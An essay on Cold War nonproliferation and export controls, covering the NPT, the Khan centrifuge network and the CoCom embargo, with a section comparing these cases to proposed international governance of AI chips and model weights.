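For more than a decade after the first Soviet test, neither superpower consistently opposed the spread of nuclear weapons to its friends. Moscow helped China's programme until the two countries fell out. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller, 2015) shows that President Eisenhower wanted European allies to have their own weapons so that American troops could eventually go home. Washington also promoted a jointly run nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force, which alarmed Moscow because West Germany would have taken part.

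The United States dropped the fleet in the mid-1960s, and in 1968 the superpowers and Britain opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for signature. Under the treaty, which came into force in 1970, the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their arsenals but promised to work towards disarmament. All other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology. Almost every state eventually joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan did not, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 before testing a bomb in 2006.

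The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to build them. These states must declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements on site, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They check whether enough material for a bomb has gone missing, which the agency defines as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The system was much worse at detecting undeclared sites. Iraq, a treaty member, hid a large weapons programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

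The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept such inspections, so Washington and Moscow could cooperate without opening their weapons plants to each other. This removed the main obstacle that Coe and Vaynman describe in their work on arms control between rivals.

India exposed another gap in May 1974, when it tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. In 1975 seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began the London meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to sell certain goods only to buyers who accepted IAEA inspections of those goods and promised not to make explosives. The superpowers cooperated well beyond this group. War on the Rocks' *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* describes them exchanging sensitive intelligence and meeting regularly on proliferation,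 so much that other states complained of collusion.

### Coe and Vaynman's explanation

Coe and Vaynman took up the complaint in an earlier article, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They combine two common views of the NPT, as a bargain most states accept willingly and as a cartel the superpowers impose on everyone else.

1. Most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one with many, and will go without the bomb if they expect their rivals to do the same.
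2. A few states want the bomb whatever others do. If they get it, their neighbours lose their reason to hold back.
3. The superpowers can stop these few by threats and pressure, but this is costly. They can afford it only if most states comply voluntarily.
4. Neither superpower will do this alone, because the other could protect the state under pressure and win it as an ally. Both must take part, or at least refrain from exploiting the other's efforts.
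5. The superpowers accept the cost only once they believe that the spread of nuclear weapons harms them. They learned this from their own allies, when France and China acquired the bomb and became more independent.

If the argument is right, the treaty substantially reduced the number of nuclear states, contrary to what earlier statistical studies found. As evidence, Coe and Vaynman document private cooperation between the superpowers and compile data on how they reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules.

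Historians and political scientists have mainly challenged the last step. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), a collection of reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti argues that Moscow worried chiefly about West Germany, not China. He says the superpowers began to cooperate because each could now destroy the other and both wanted to stabilise Europe. Miller gives more weight to the Chinese test of October 1964, arguing that it made American officials fear that one new nuclear state would produce others, including hostile ones, and that they therefore stopped making exceptions for friends and sought a general ban. Coe replies, in an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of Miller's work, that this account neglects the Soviet Union.

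Coe has a point, since American fears alone cannot explain why Moscow helped to write and enforce the treaty. But Nuti's account explains Soviet behaviour at least as well as the theory of troublesome allies does. If Nuti is right, the history supports Boudreaux and colleagues' doubts about a similar agreement on AI. But if the superpowers cooperated to control their allies, rivals might reach such an agreement even over a technology less frightening than nuclear weapons.

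### Other reasons for the small number of nuclear states

President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear states. There were four at the time and there are nine now, although more than thirty countries have explored acquiring nuclear weapons. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between his warning and the outcome does not by itself measure the treaty's effect.

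Alliances help explain why nuclear weapons did not spread further. Carnegie Endowment (2010) notes that states under American or Soviet protection had less need for a bomb. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil, 2026) describes an explicit exchange in which Washington offers protection and its partners renounce nuclear weapons. Patrons also gained leverage because they could withdraw their protection. The United States used its influence in the 1970s to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

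Technical difficulty slowed nuclear programmes but did not stop determined governments. Gordin notes that no state has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project's three and a half years. But China was poor when it tested its first bomb in 1964, and the later spread of centrifuges made enrichment easier to hide.

Many governments never much wanted the bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s who called the idea of a Brazilian bomb stupid because the country faced no threats. His navy was nevertheless running a secret enrichment programme, so even a government that saw no use for a bomb might want the means to build one.

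The effect of norms is the hardest to establish. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have made nuclear weapons less respectable, but governments that did not want them were the most likely to sign. Norms could explain why South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, but the Soviet and Cuban threat on its borders had also receded by then.

Most of these explanations are compatible with Coe and Vaynman's. Low demand and alliance guarantees keep the number of states needing coercion small. Coercion seems to have mattered too, since South Korea and Taiwan both had active programmes when Washington stepped in. The treaty therefore probably prevented some states from getting the bomb, though nobody can say how many.

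### Exceptions for friends

Both superpowers set the rule aside when it conflicted with more urgent aims. The United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. When that failed, it settled for understandings that these countries would not test or announce their weapons. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. The US defence secretary, Harold Brown, said his government still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

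Moscow behaved similarly towards India. In the 1960s it resented Indian criticism of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which might have encouraged West Germany to stay out. Nuti, citing the historian Balazs Szalontai, writes that by the time of India's test in 1974, West Germany had signed and a nuclear India could help to balance China. The Soviet government did not criticise the test, though it joined the new Nuclear Suppliers Group a year later.

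In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from a rule, in place since 1992, that required most buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India had refused to accept them. The Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner and persuaded the other members, who decide by consensus, to agree to the exemption. India placed its civilian reactors under inspection and reaffirmed its moratorium on testing, but kept its military facilities closed. China later sold Pakistan more reactors without seeking an exemption, saying that an older contract covered them.

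These exceptions did not destroy the treaty, and the understandings with Israel and South Africa at least avoided open tests that might have pushed their neighbours to follow. But the exceptions suggest that rivals enforce a common rule most reliably against states that neither needs. The rivals' support for the treaty may now be weakening. Chevreuil reports that some in Washington have begun to reconsider whether allies should forgo nuclear weapons, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the treaty depends on.

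### How AI researchers use the nuclear case

Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium, a physical input that governments can count and withhold. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a treaty on chips and argues that they are in one respect a better target than nuclear goods, because fewer companies make them. Each good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. The history of uranium suggests that this advantage may not last, since Groves's monopoly set off a search that ended it. But a new chip industry is much harder to create than a mine, so a monopoly on chips could last longer.

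The nuclear comparison is weaker for detection. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, point out that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also see no nuclear counterpart to releasing a trained model's weights. Fuchs's drawings were useless without plutonium, which took the Soviet Union years to produce, whereas weights are already a finished model.

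AI also differs from nuclear technology in its civilian use. Nuclear inspectors visit a limited number of reactors, fuel plants and laboratories, most of which belong to governments or regulated utilities. Private companies develop AI as a general-purpose technology, and strict controls on it would affect businesses throughout the economy. Critics whom Hatz cites add that the bombing of Hiroshima gave governments a common understanding of the nuclear danger, and that they have no such understanding of the danger from AI.

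Nuclear programmes also move slowly. A state needs several years to build reactors or enrichment plants, which gives other governments time to notice and respond, whereas AI can change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, thinks AI agreements could still become about as verifiable as nuclear ones if they focus on chips and governments develop inspection methods in advance.

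Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies would not work for AI. The philosopher Toby Ord draws such a lesson from wartime espionage. He expects that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, the key ideas behind a very powerful AI system would leak and rival teams would be close behind. Developers who put off safety research until just before building such a system, relying on secrecy to protect their lead, would therefore have little time for it.

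## Gas centrifuges and the Khan network

Early nuclear programmes needed reactors or enrichment plants that were too large to hide easily. Gas centrifuges could enrich uranium in an ordinary industrial building. In 1960 and 1961 the United States and three allies agreed to keep the newest designs secret. About 14 years later a Pakistani engineer copied them at a Dutch contractor, and the network he built to equip Pakistan later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

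### A plant that is easy to hide

A gas centrifuge is a tube of uranium gas that spins very fast. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. Each machine raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so a plant links many of them in a cascade. Albright explains in *Peddling Peril* that reactor fuel contains 3 or 4 per cent uranium-235, while bomb makers usually want at least 80 to 90 per cent. The same machines can produce either, so a government can build a plant for its power stations and later use it for weapons.

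Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that gas centrifuges changed what a small state could do. The United States had enriched most of its uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

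A centrifuge plant is hard for outsiders to detect. According to *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), an Oak Ridge chemist reported in 1961 that the chances of locating one built for secrecy were "very poor". It used little power, took up little space and held little uranium. American officials had concluded a year earlier that reactors were harder to hide and needed more workers and more specialised equipment. However, centrifuge plants do give off heat, which probably helped analysts find a covert site in North Korea, according to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*.

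### From a Soviet laboratory to a secrecy agreement

The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but abandoned them because they kept breaking down. Soviet forces captured the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe at the end of the war and put him to work on centrifuges with the German physicist Max Steenbeck. Their machine was much simpler than the American ones and ran reliably. Zippe returned to the West in 1956. The US Atomic Energy Commission questioned him in Washington the next year, then hired him to rebuild the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia in an unclassified project. He later took his knowledge to European firms.

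The United States had already tried once to block a centrifuge sale. In 1954, when the Allies still controlled West German nuclear work, they stopped a German firm from selling three small centrifuges to Brazil. Brazil bought them a few years later, after the occupation ended.

By 1960 West German and Dutch researchers were making good progress on centrifuges and working openly, so American secrecy alone would have achieved little. The US Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department asked Bonn, The Hague and London to classify new work. West German officials worried that secrecy would make the work look like weapons research, which their treaties forbade. British experts thought that enough was already in print to build an inefficient plant. John McCone, the commission's chairman, doubted that anyone could keep the secret but thought it "worth trying".

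The negotiations leaked, and in October 1960 the New York Times and the Washington Post ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make a bomb. All four governments had agreed by early 1961, without signing anything.

An American estimate from 1964 suggests that secrecy could delay a centrifuge plant by two or three years in countries with some industry. The contractor Union Carbide prepared the figures for the Atomic Energy Commission, and the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports them. An advanced industrial country such as Sweden would need eight years to build a small secret plant, or five if it knew about American progress. A country such as Brazil or India would need about nine years, or seven with that knowledge. The study put Pakistan in the least industrialised group, which could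 build a plant only with foreign advisers, imported equipment and knowledge of American work, and would still need about nine years.

### Khan at the Dutch contractor

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and the following year founded the Urenco consortium to enrich uranium commercially. Urenco relied on a network of private contractors. One of them, the Dutch engineering firm FDO, hired the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan in May 1972.

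Urenco's rules required the three governments to approve any employee from another country who would see its secrets. According to Albright, Khan's employer, FDO, avoided this by estimating that he would see only less sensitive material. The Dutch security service, the BVD, checked him and found nothing suspicious. His clearance covered only low-level Dutch information, but his colleagues ignored the limit. In 1974 FDO assigned him to translate German documents, and at Urenco's plant in Almelo he had access to secret Dutch and German designs. He took drawings home, and FDO let his wife translate classified papers without a clearance.

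In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help. Pakistan began a secret centrifuge programme in early 1975, and Khan reportedly sent it designs and lists of suppliers while still working at FDO.

People in the industry had several chances to notice what Khan was doing. In 1974 an employee of Urenco's Dutch partner discovered that Khan had been questioning its suppliers, but assumed that FDO might have its own centrifuge project. In August 1975 a Pakistani diplomat telephoned an American-owned company, claimed to work for a Belgian nuclear firm, and asked about a component developed specifically for Urenco. The company became suspicious, and its warning reached Urenco's Dutch partner. A French firm then received an order from the Pakistani embassy in Brussels and recognised that it came from an internal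 Dutch report. That autumn Khan asked suppliers suspicious questions at a trade fair in Basel. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that his neighbours told the BVD that a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates often visited his house.

A ministry official told the economics minister, Ruud Lubbers, that he seemed to have found a spy. Lubbers did not order an arrest. He said later that he "did not think about proliferation at that very moment", and he saw Khan mainly as a commercial threat to Urenco. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, and the BVD followed him without finding clear evidence of espionage. Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975, supposedly on holiday.

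The Dutch government did not investigate at the time what Khan had taken, and it did not tell Britain or West Germany, although its treaty obligations required it to. Khan's colleague Frits Veerman warned the BVD. The Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) recounts that the authorities arrested Veerman and questioned him for three days. Senior American officials learned of Khan's project only in 1978.

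In 2005 Lubbers gave another explanation, that the CIA had wanted to leave Khan free and follow him (Dawn, *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). The CIA's station chief in the Netherlands in 1975 told Albright that he had not known Khan's name. Both men had reputations to protect, but a CIA request to trace a nuclear network fits poorly with Lubbers's statement that proliferation was not on his mind.

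### Buying the parts

Pakistan could not manufacture most of the parts shown in the stolen drawings. Khan wrote that trying would have taken so long that the project would have ended at an early stage. Instead, he bought parts and machinery piece by piece, often from firms he had met through Urenco. Export rules covered equipment designed for enrichment but missed many unfinished parts and ordinary industrial goods.

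The Dutch company VDT exported 6,200 steel tubes to Pakistan between November 1976 and September 1979, when customs officers stopped another 300. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a study based partly on Dutch government papers, finds that the managers believed the tubes were for centrifuges. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had known about the deal from the start. VDT still escaped conviction in 1984 because the court found no proof that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges.

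Henk Slebos, a Dutch businessman who had studied with Khan, supplied the Pakistani programme for almost three decades. In 1977 his former employer told officials that Slebos had shown him centrifuge drawings, but the BVD decided not to investigate further. In 1985 a court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison for exporting an electronic instrument without a licence. On appeal he received a suspended sentence and a fine of about €9,000.

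Dutch officials blocked some of Slebos's orders. According to his lawyers, when officials refused a licence for one machine tool, the Pakistani buyer bought two identical machines directly from Japan. A Dutch trader lost the sale, but the refusal didn't stop Pakistan from getting the machine.

### Why governments let sales pass

The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs was responsible for both the country's enrichment industry and its export licences. A full investigation would have embarrassed the ministry in front of Urenco's other partners. Slijper suggests that the same fear protected the electronics company Philips, which had sold equipment that reached Pakistan through intermediaries.

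The United States held back partly because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The National Security Archive calls the attempt to stop Pakistan's programme "half-hearted". According to Albright, the CIA let Khan operate in the 1980s and 1990s to learn more about his contacts.

Each ally could also leave the problem to the other. Lubbers said that Washington asked the Dutch not to act against Khan in 1986, and he came to see the matter as "American business". Richard Barlow, then a CIA analyst, recalled that American officials constantly raised Slebos and Khan with the Dutch and got nowhere. The accounts conflict, but Slijper points out that the Dutch did not lack information, whichever government was unwilling to act.

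### Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan began supplying Iran with designs and equipment in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s his network was selling more advanced technology. Its customers also included Libya and North Korea. Many of the middlemen were European, and they used front companies and declared false destinations, as chip smugglers do now.

American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya. They had penetrated the network so thoroughly that they could follow parts from the factory. In October 2003 this led to the seizure of five containers of enrichment equipment from the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in early 2004, just over 28 years after he left the Netherlands, and Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him.

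Watching the network before closing it made the seizure possible and exposed several customers at once. It also gave Iran and North Korea time to receive what they had ordered.

### Kemp's case against relying on controls

Kemp, a nuclear engineer and former adviser to the US State Department, concludes that nearly every state could now build gas centrifuges without foreign help. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Accounts of how many succeeded vary slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) says 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, while Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help.

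Small teams could develop centrifuges. In an earlier history, Kemp describes a Union Carbide group of no more than 15 people that learned to make every component and ran a working cascade within 15 months. He estimates that countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own took two years on average.

These figures are weaker evidence about poor countries than they seem. Union Carbide could draw on Zippe's results and on American industry, and Kemp's independent developers include Italy and Sweden. His claim about developing countries rests partly on the argument that their industries have since become advanced enough to build a 1960s centrifuge. Designing one and making its parts once took the best tools available, but Kemp says this barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He put the price of a small plant at perhaps $20 million in 2014.

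### Evidence that controls caused delay

Kemp accepts that controls still limit the spread of more powerful centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb. They also hinder governments that run research badly. Libya and Iraq both failed to build a bomb, and Kemp thinks weak institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, reads Kemp's evidence as showing that controls can delay a programme but not stop it.

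Montgomery concludes that Khan's network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The plans Khan stole were incomplete, described a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned, and did not explain its designers' choices. Pakistan nevertheless dropped a simpler design to pursue it, and by Kemp's estimate took six years to complete its version. Iran inherited the same difficulties and did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009. North Korea did better and was probably making its own parts by 2009, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium.

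Buying abroad also made the programmes easier to detect and disrupt. Khan's customers all needed similar parts, so intelligence services knew which orders to look for, and governments could tighten export rules on those parts. Knowledge of the machines later helped saboteurs damage Iran's plant with the Stuxnet computer virus.

Pakistan had less industry than Sweden or Italy and might have been slow with any machine, so the difference between six years and two does not measure the effect of export controls or of Khan's designs. Khan's claim that the project would have died without foreign parts suggests that stricter controls could have done more, though he had an interest in making his contacts look indispensable. The evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that controls hinder states that depend on imports and do much less against a state that makes a simple machine at home.

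The time gained from the secrecy agreement is equally hard to measure. The agreement lasted about 14 years before Khan broke it, and Pakistan needed roughly six more to complete its centrifuge. But Pakistan had no centrifuge programme until 1975, so much of that time was due to a lack of demand. Union Carbide's estimate of two or three years is probably a better guide for countries with some industry. Secrecy was a greater obstacle for Pakistan until Khan, a Pakistani citizen, got a job with a contractor.

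The United States guarded its part of the secret closely, clearing only about 600 people for centrifuge work through 1966, compared with around half a million for nuclear weapons information. Those limits did not cover hiring at a Dutch subcontractor, just as Soviet secrecy had failed once Zippe returned home. In both cases, someone who had worked on the design took it across a border.

Kemp argues that governments should now pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons, because technical barriers will keep falling. Most countries that learned to build centrifuges have not built a bomb. He attributes this largely to their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, which a weapons programme would put at risk.

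## The Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies also ran an embargo much wider than the centrifuge secrecy agreement, which covered one machine and four governments. The embargo withheld weapons, nuclear goods and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet bloc and China. The allies coordinated it through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a group of supplier countries based in Paris. The Soviet Union evaded the embargo throughout, but it was still far behind the West in computing when the Cold War ended.

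### Members, lists and vetoes

CoCom started work in January 1950 with the United States, Britain, France, Italy and the Benelux countries. Eight more states, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953. Spain followed in the 1980s and Australia in 1989, bringing the membership to 17. Sweden, Switzerland and Austria stayed out, although Sweden and Switzerland made some of the goods on CoCom's control lists.

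No treaty bound CoCom's members. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says they probably never put their understanding in writing. Each government carried out CoCom's decisions through its own export licences, and CoCom could not punish a government that ignored them. West German officials thought a formal organisation would probably collapse, because France would not acknowledge it publicly and parliaments would have to debate the embargo.

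Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* examines how the allies came to cooperate effectively in CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls. American aid was the main reason at first. In 1949 Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in aid, while its total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The US threatened by law to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc, but never did so. The allies stayed in CoCom even after their trade with the East overtook American aid in 1955. Most still saw a Soviet military threat, and Japan could also cite the CoCom list to refuse requests from Moscow or Beijing.

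CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use technology such as computers and jet engines. CoCom banned some items on this list, set quotas for others, and allowed sales of a third group if the exporting country monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew to 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War. By July 1958 the members had cut it to 118, partly because European governments wanted more trade.

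A company that wanted to sell a banned item could ask its government to seek an exception. CoCom delegates considered these requests every week, and a single objection could block one. They approved the great majority, rejecting only 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States had objected to 30 of those 31. A government could invoke its national interest and allow a sale despite a refusal, but governments did this only about a dozen times in CoCom's first 30 years.

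Changes to the lists also required unanimity, so one member could keep an item on them after the others had lost faith in the control. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of an American study published in 1987, warns that the others might then accept the rule publicly but enforce it laxly. The study recommends keeping unanimity for adding items but dropping it for removing them.

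### The quarrel between Washington and its allies

Mastanduno (1990) writes in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* that few issues divided the Atlantic alliance as much as trade with the East. American officials generally wanted broader restrictions than their allies did. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that they accepted controls on weapons but disliked many of the limits on dual-use goods and wanted to protect export jobs. One of them said, "When the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter."

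The United States kept its own, longer list of restricted goods and claimed control over American goods even after they were sold abroad. A French company that wanted to resell an American computer to the East needed permission from Washington as well as Paris. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that no other member imposed such re-export controls. Allies saw them as a sign of mistrust and an infringement of their sovereignty.

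They also suspected the United States of using the rules to help its own companies. The United States made about half of all exception requests in the 1970s, and it often missed the 18-day deadline for deciding on other countries' requests. The National Academies' panel looked for evidence that the United States was manipulating the process for commercial gain and found none. Its slow review, which involved several departments, is enough to explain the delays, and its lead in computers helps explain its many requests.

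Washington's extra restrictions sometimes cost American companies business without keeping goods from the Soviet Union. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision the following April, but the contract eventually went to a French company.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the allies to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years. The members later added robotics and chipmaking equipment to the list and removed less powerful computers, which settled a ten-year dispute. In the same period they quarrelled bitterly over American attempts to stop European companies from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline. The allies cooperated best when they could see a military reason for a control. In 1987 the National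 Academies judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect", and thought its weakest part was the surveillance of exports to non-member countries.

### The Soviet collection programme

Know-how began to leak as soon as CoCom started work. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers from the Rosenberg spy ring, fled east in 1950 and later helped found the Soviet microelectronics industry. In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T to collect Western science and technology. Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* a Soviet visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. He and a few colleagues suspected an organised campaign but had only anecdotal evidence.

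In 1981, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, who evaluated the material that Directorate T collected, gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents under the code name Farewell. They provided proof of a system in which Soviet weapons designers submitted requests, and the Military Industrial Commission assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) published many of the figures.

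| Collection for Soviet military industry, 1976–80 | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Pieces of equipment obtained | more than 30,000 |
| Technical documents obtained | over 400,000 |
| Requests fully met | over 3,500 |
| Research costs saved by the two ministries that gained most | about $800 million |

About half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents went into use. Soviet officials estimated that papers on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved about five years in developing a similar radar. The programme's managers had reason to exaggerate its success, but their estimates of the savings probably leave out capital costs.

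Estimates of the collectors' success rate vary widely. Weiss says that Directorate T's collectors met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requirements. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* gives 50 per cent for the whole programme over five years, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense says about a third of requirements were fully or partly met each year. The estimates may differ because the sources count different collectors and periods. The Pentagon paper treats the unmet requests as a sign that export controls and counterintelligence had some effect.

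Export controls could stop only some of these losses. Soviet officials estimated that about 70 per cent of the items obtained in the West were export-controlled, but the National Academies concluded that espionage gave the Soviet military its most valuable gains. Licensing does not stop an engineer from selling secret radar drawings. It matters more against diversion, in which a buyer obtains goods under a false pretext and ships them on. The West German trader Richard Mueller reportedly ran more than 75 front companies at one point. In 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven advanced VAX computers, bought through companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

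The CIA used the Farewell documents to plant faulty goods in the supply chain, including computer chips and gas turbines. Western governments also expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Weiss, who had proposed the deception, writes that Soviet technology collection never recovered. That probably overstates the effect, since in July 1986 American officials uncovered another diversion of computers worth tens of millions of dollars, apparently to the Soviet Union.

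### The propeller machines

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved companies in two member countries. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the machines were two storeys high and could shape ship propellers up to 30 feet across. The Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controls and software. Toshiba Machine sold four smaller machines in 1983.

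CoCom banned the export of machine tools that could move along three or more axes at once. The larger machines sold had nine axes and the smaller ones five. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a permitted two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told its government that the controllers it supplied were for less advanced machines. Lawyers later hired by the parent company, Toshiba, found that Toshiba Machine's top management had approved the sales. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, the lawyers' report describes burned records and silenced whistle-blowers.

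Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the Japanese trading company that had arranged the first contact tried to blackmail those involved and then reported them to CoCom. In the other, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and looked for the cause. Both may be partly true, but the licensing system, which had accepted the false papers, did not detect the sale in either account. The case became public in 1987, six years after the first contract. By then Japanese prosecutors had missed the deadline for charging anyone over the machines themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that a Tokyo court convicted the Toshiba unit and two executives only for the parts and software they supplied afterwards.

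Smoother propellers make less noise, so the machines could help submarines avoid detection. The size of the effect is disputed. Some claimed that the sale made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a sound way to measure it.

Toshiba argued that the Soviet Union already had similar technology from France. Norwegian police found some support for this convenient defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Many went to military plants, where they helped to make submarine propellers and nuclear arms. The 1985 Pentagon paper, published before the scandal, also lists a Western acoustic analyser that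 Soviet engineers used to quieten submarines. The Toshiba machines probably helped to make Soviet submarines quieter, but they can't account for the whole improvement.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, several times what the Soviet Union had paid for the machines. Members of the US Congress proposed banning imports of Toshiba products for two to five years. Galeev and Sastry point out that other serious diversions drew no such response, and attribute the severity partly to American fears of Japanese competition. The United States could now use access to its market to punish breaches of a rule that CoCom itself could not enforce.

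### How much of the Soviet lag the embargo caused

The National Academies estimated in 1987 that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. Roald Sagdeev, a former science adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, however, wrote that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and attributed much of the Soviet gain to imported chipmaking equipment.

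These estimates are hard to reconcile. The National Academies' figure is an average over many technologies, so microelectronics could have been an exception, but Sagdeev's estimate is specifically for microelectronics. The Pentagon paper also argued for tighter controls, which may have influenced its estimate.

Much of the lag in Soviet computing began with Soviet decisions. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, shows that the Soviet Union started close to the frontier. Its first stored-program computer ran in 1951, two years after Britain's and one year after America's. But Soviet planners saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, and the armed forces did not press for better ones. The Soviet Union built perhaps 3,000 of its M-20 and M-220 computers in about 15 years, while IBM built over 14,000 of one series in three years. Complete Western computers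 were available to buy from 1959, but Soviet travel restrictions kept engineers away from foreign colleagues.

Soviet industry also struggled to copy what it obtained. It is hard to tell from a chip how it was manufactured, and even American companies with every detail available needed time and care to duplicate a product in their own foreign factories. Soviet engineers did copy an Intel microprocessor so closely that they kept its part number. But a copy appears only after the original, and the National Academies' panel thought that depending on dated Western designs might even have widened the gap. Planning made matters worse. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants and the state tourism agency pursued the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* argues that an importer gains lasting benefits only if it can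 absorb a technology, spread it beyond a few showcase sites and improve on it.

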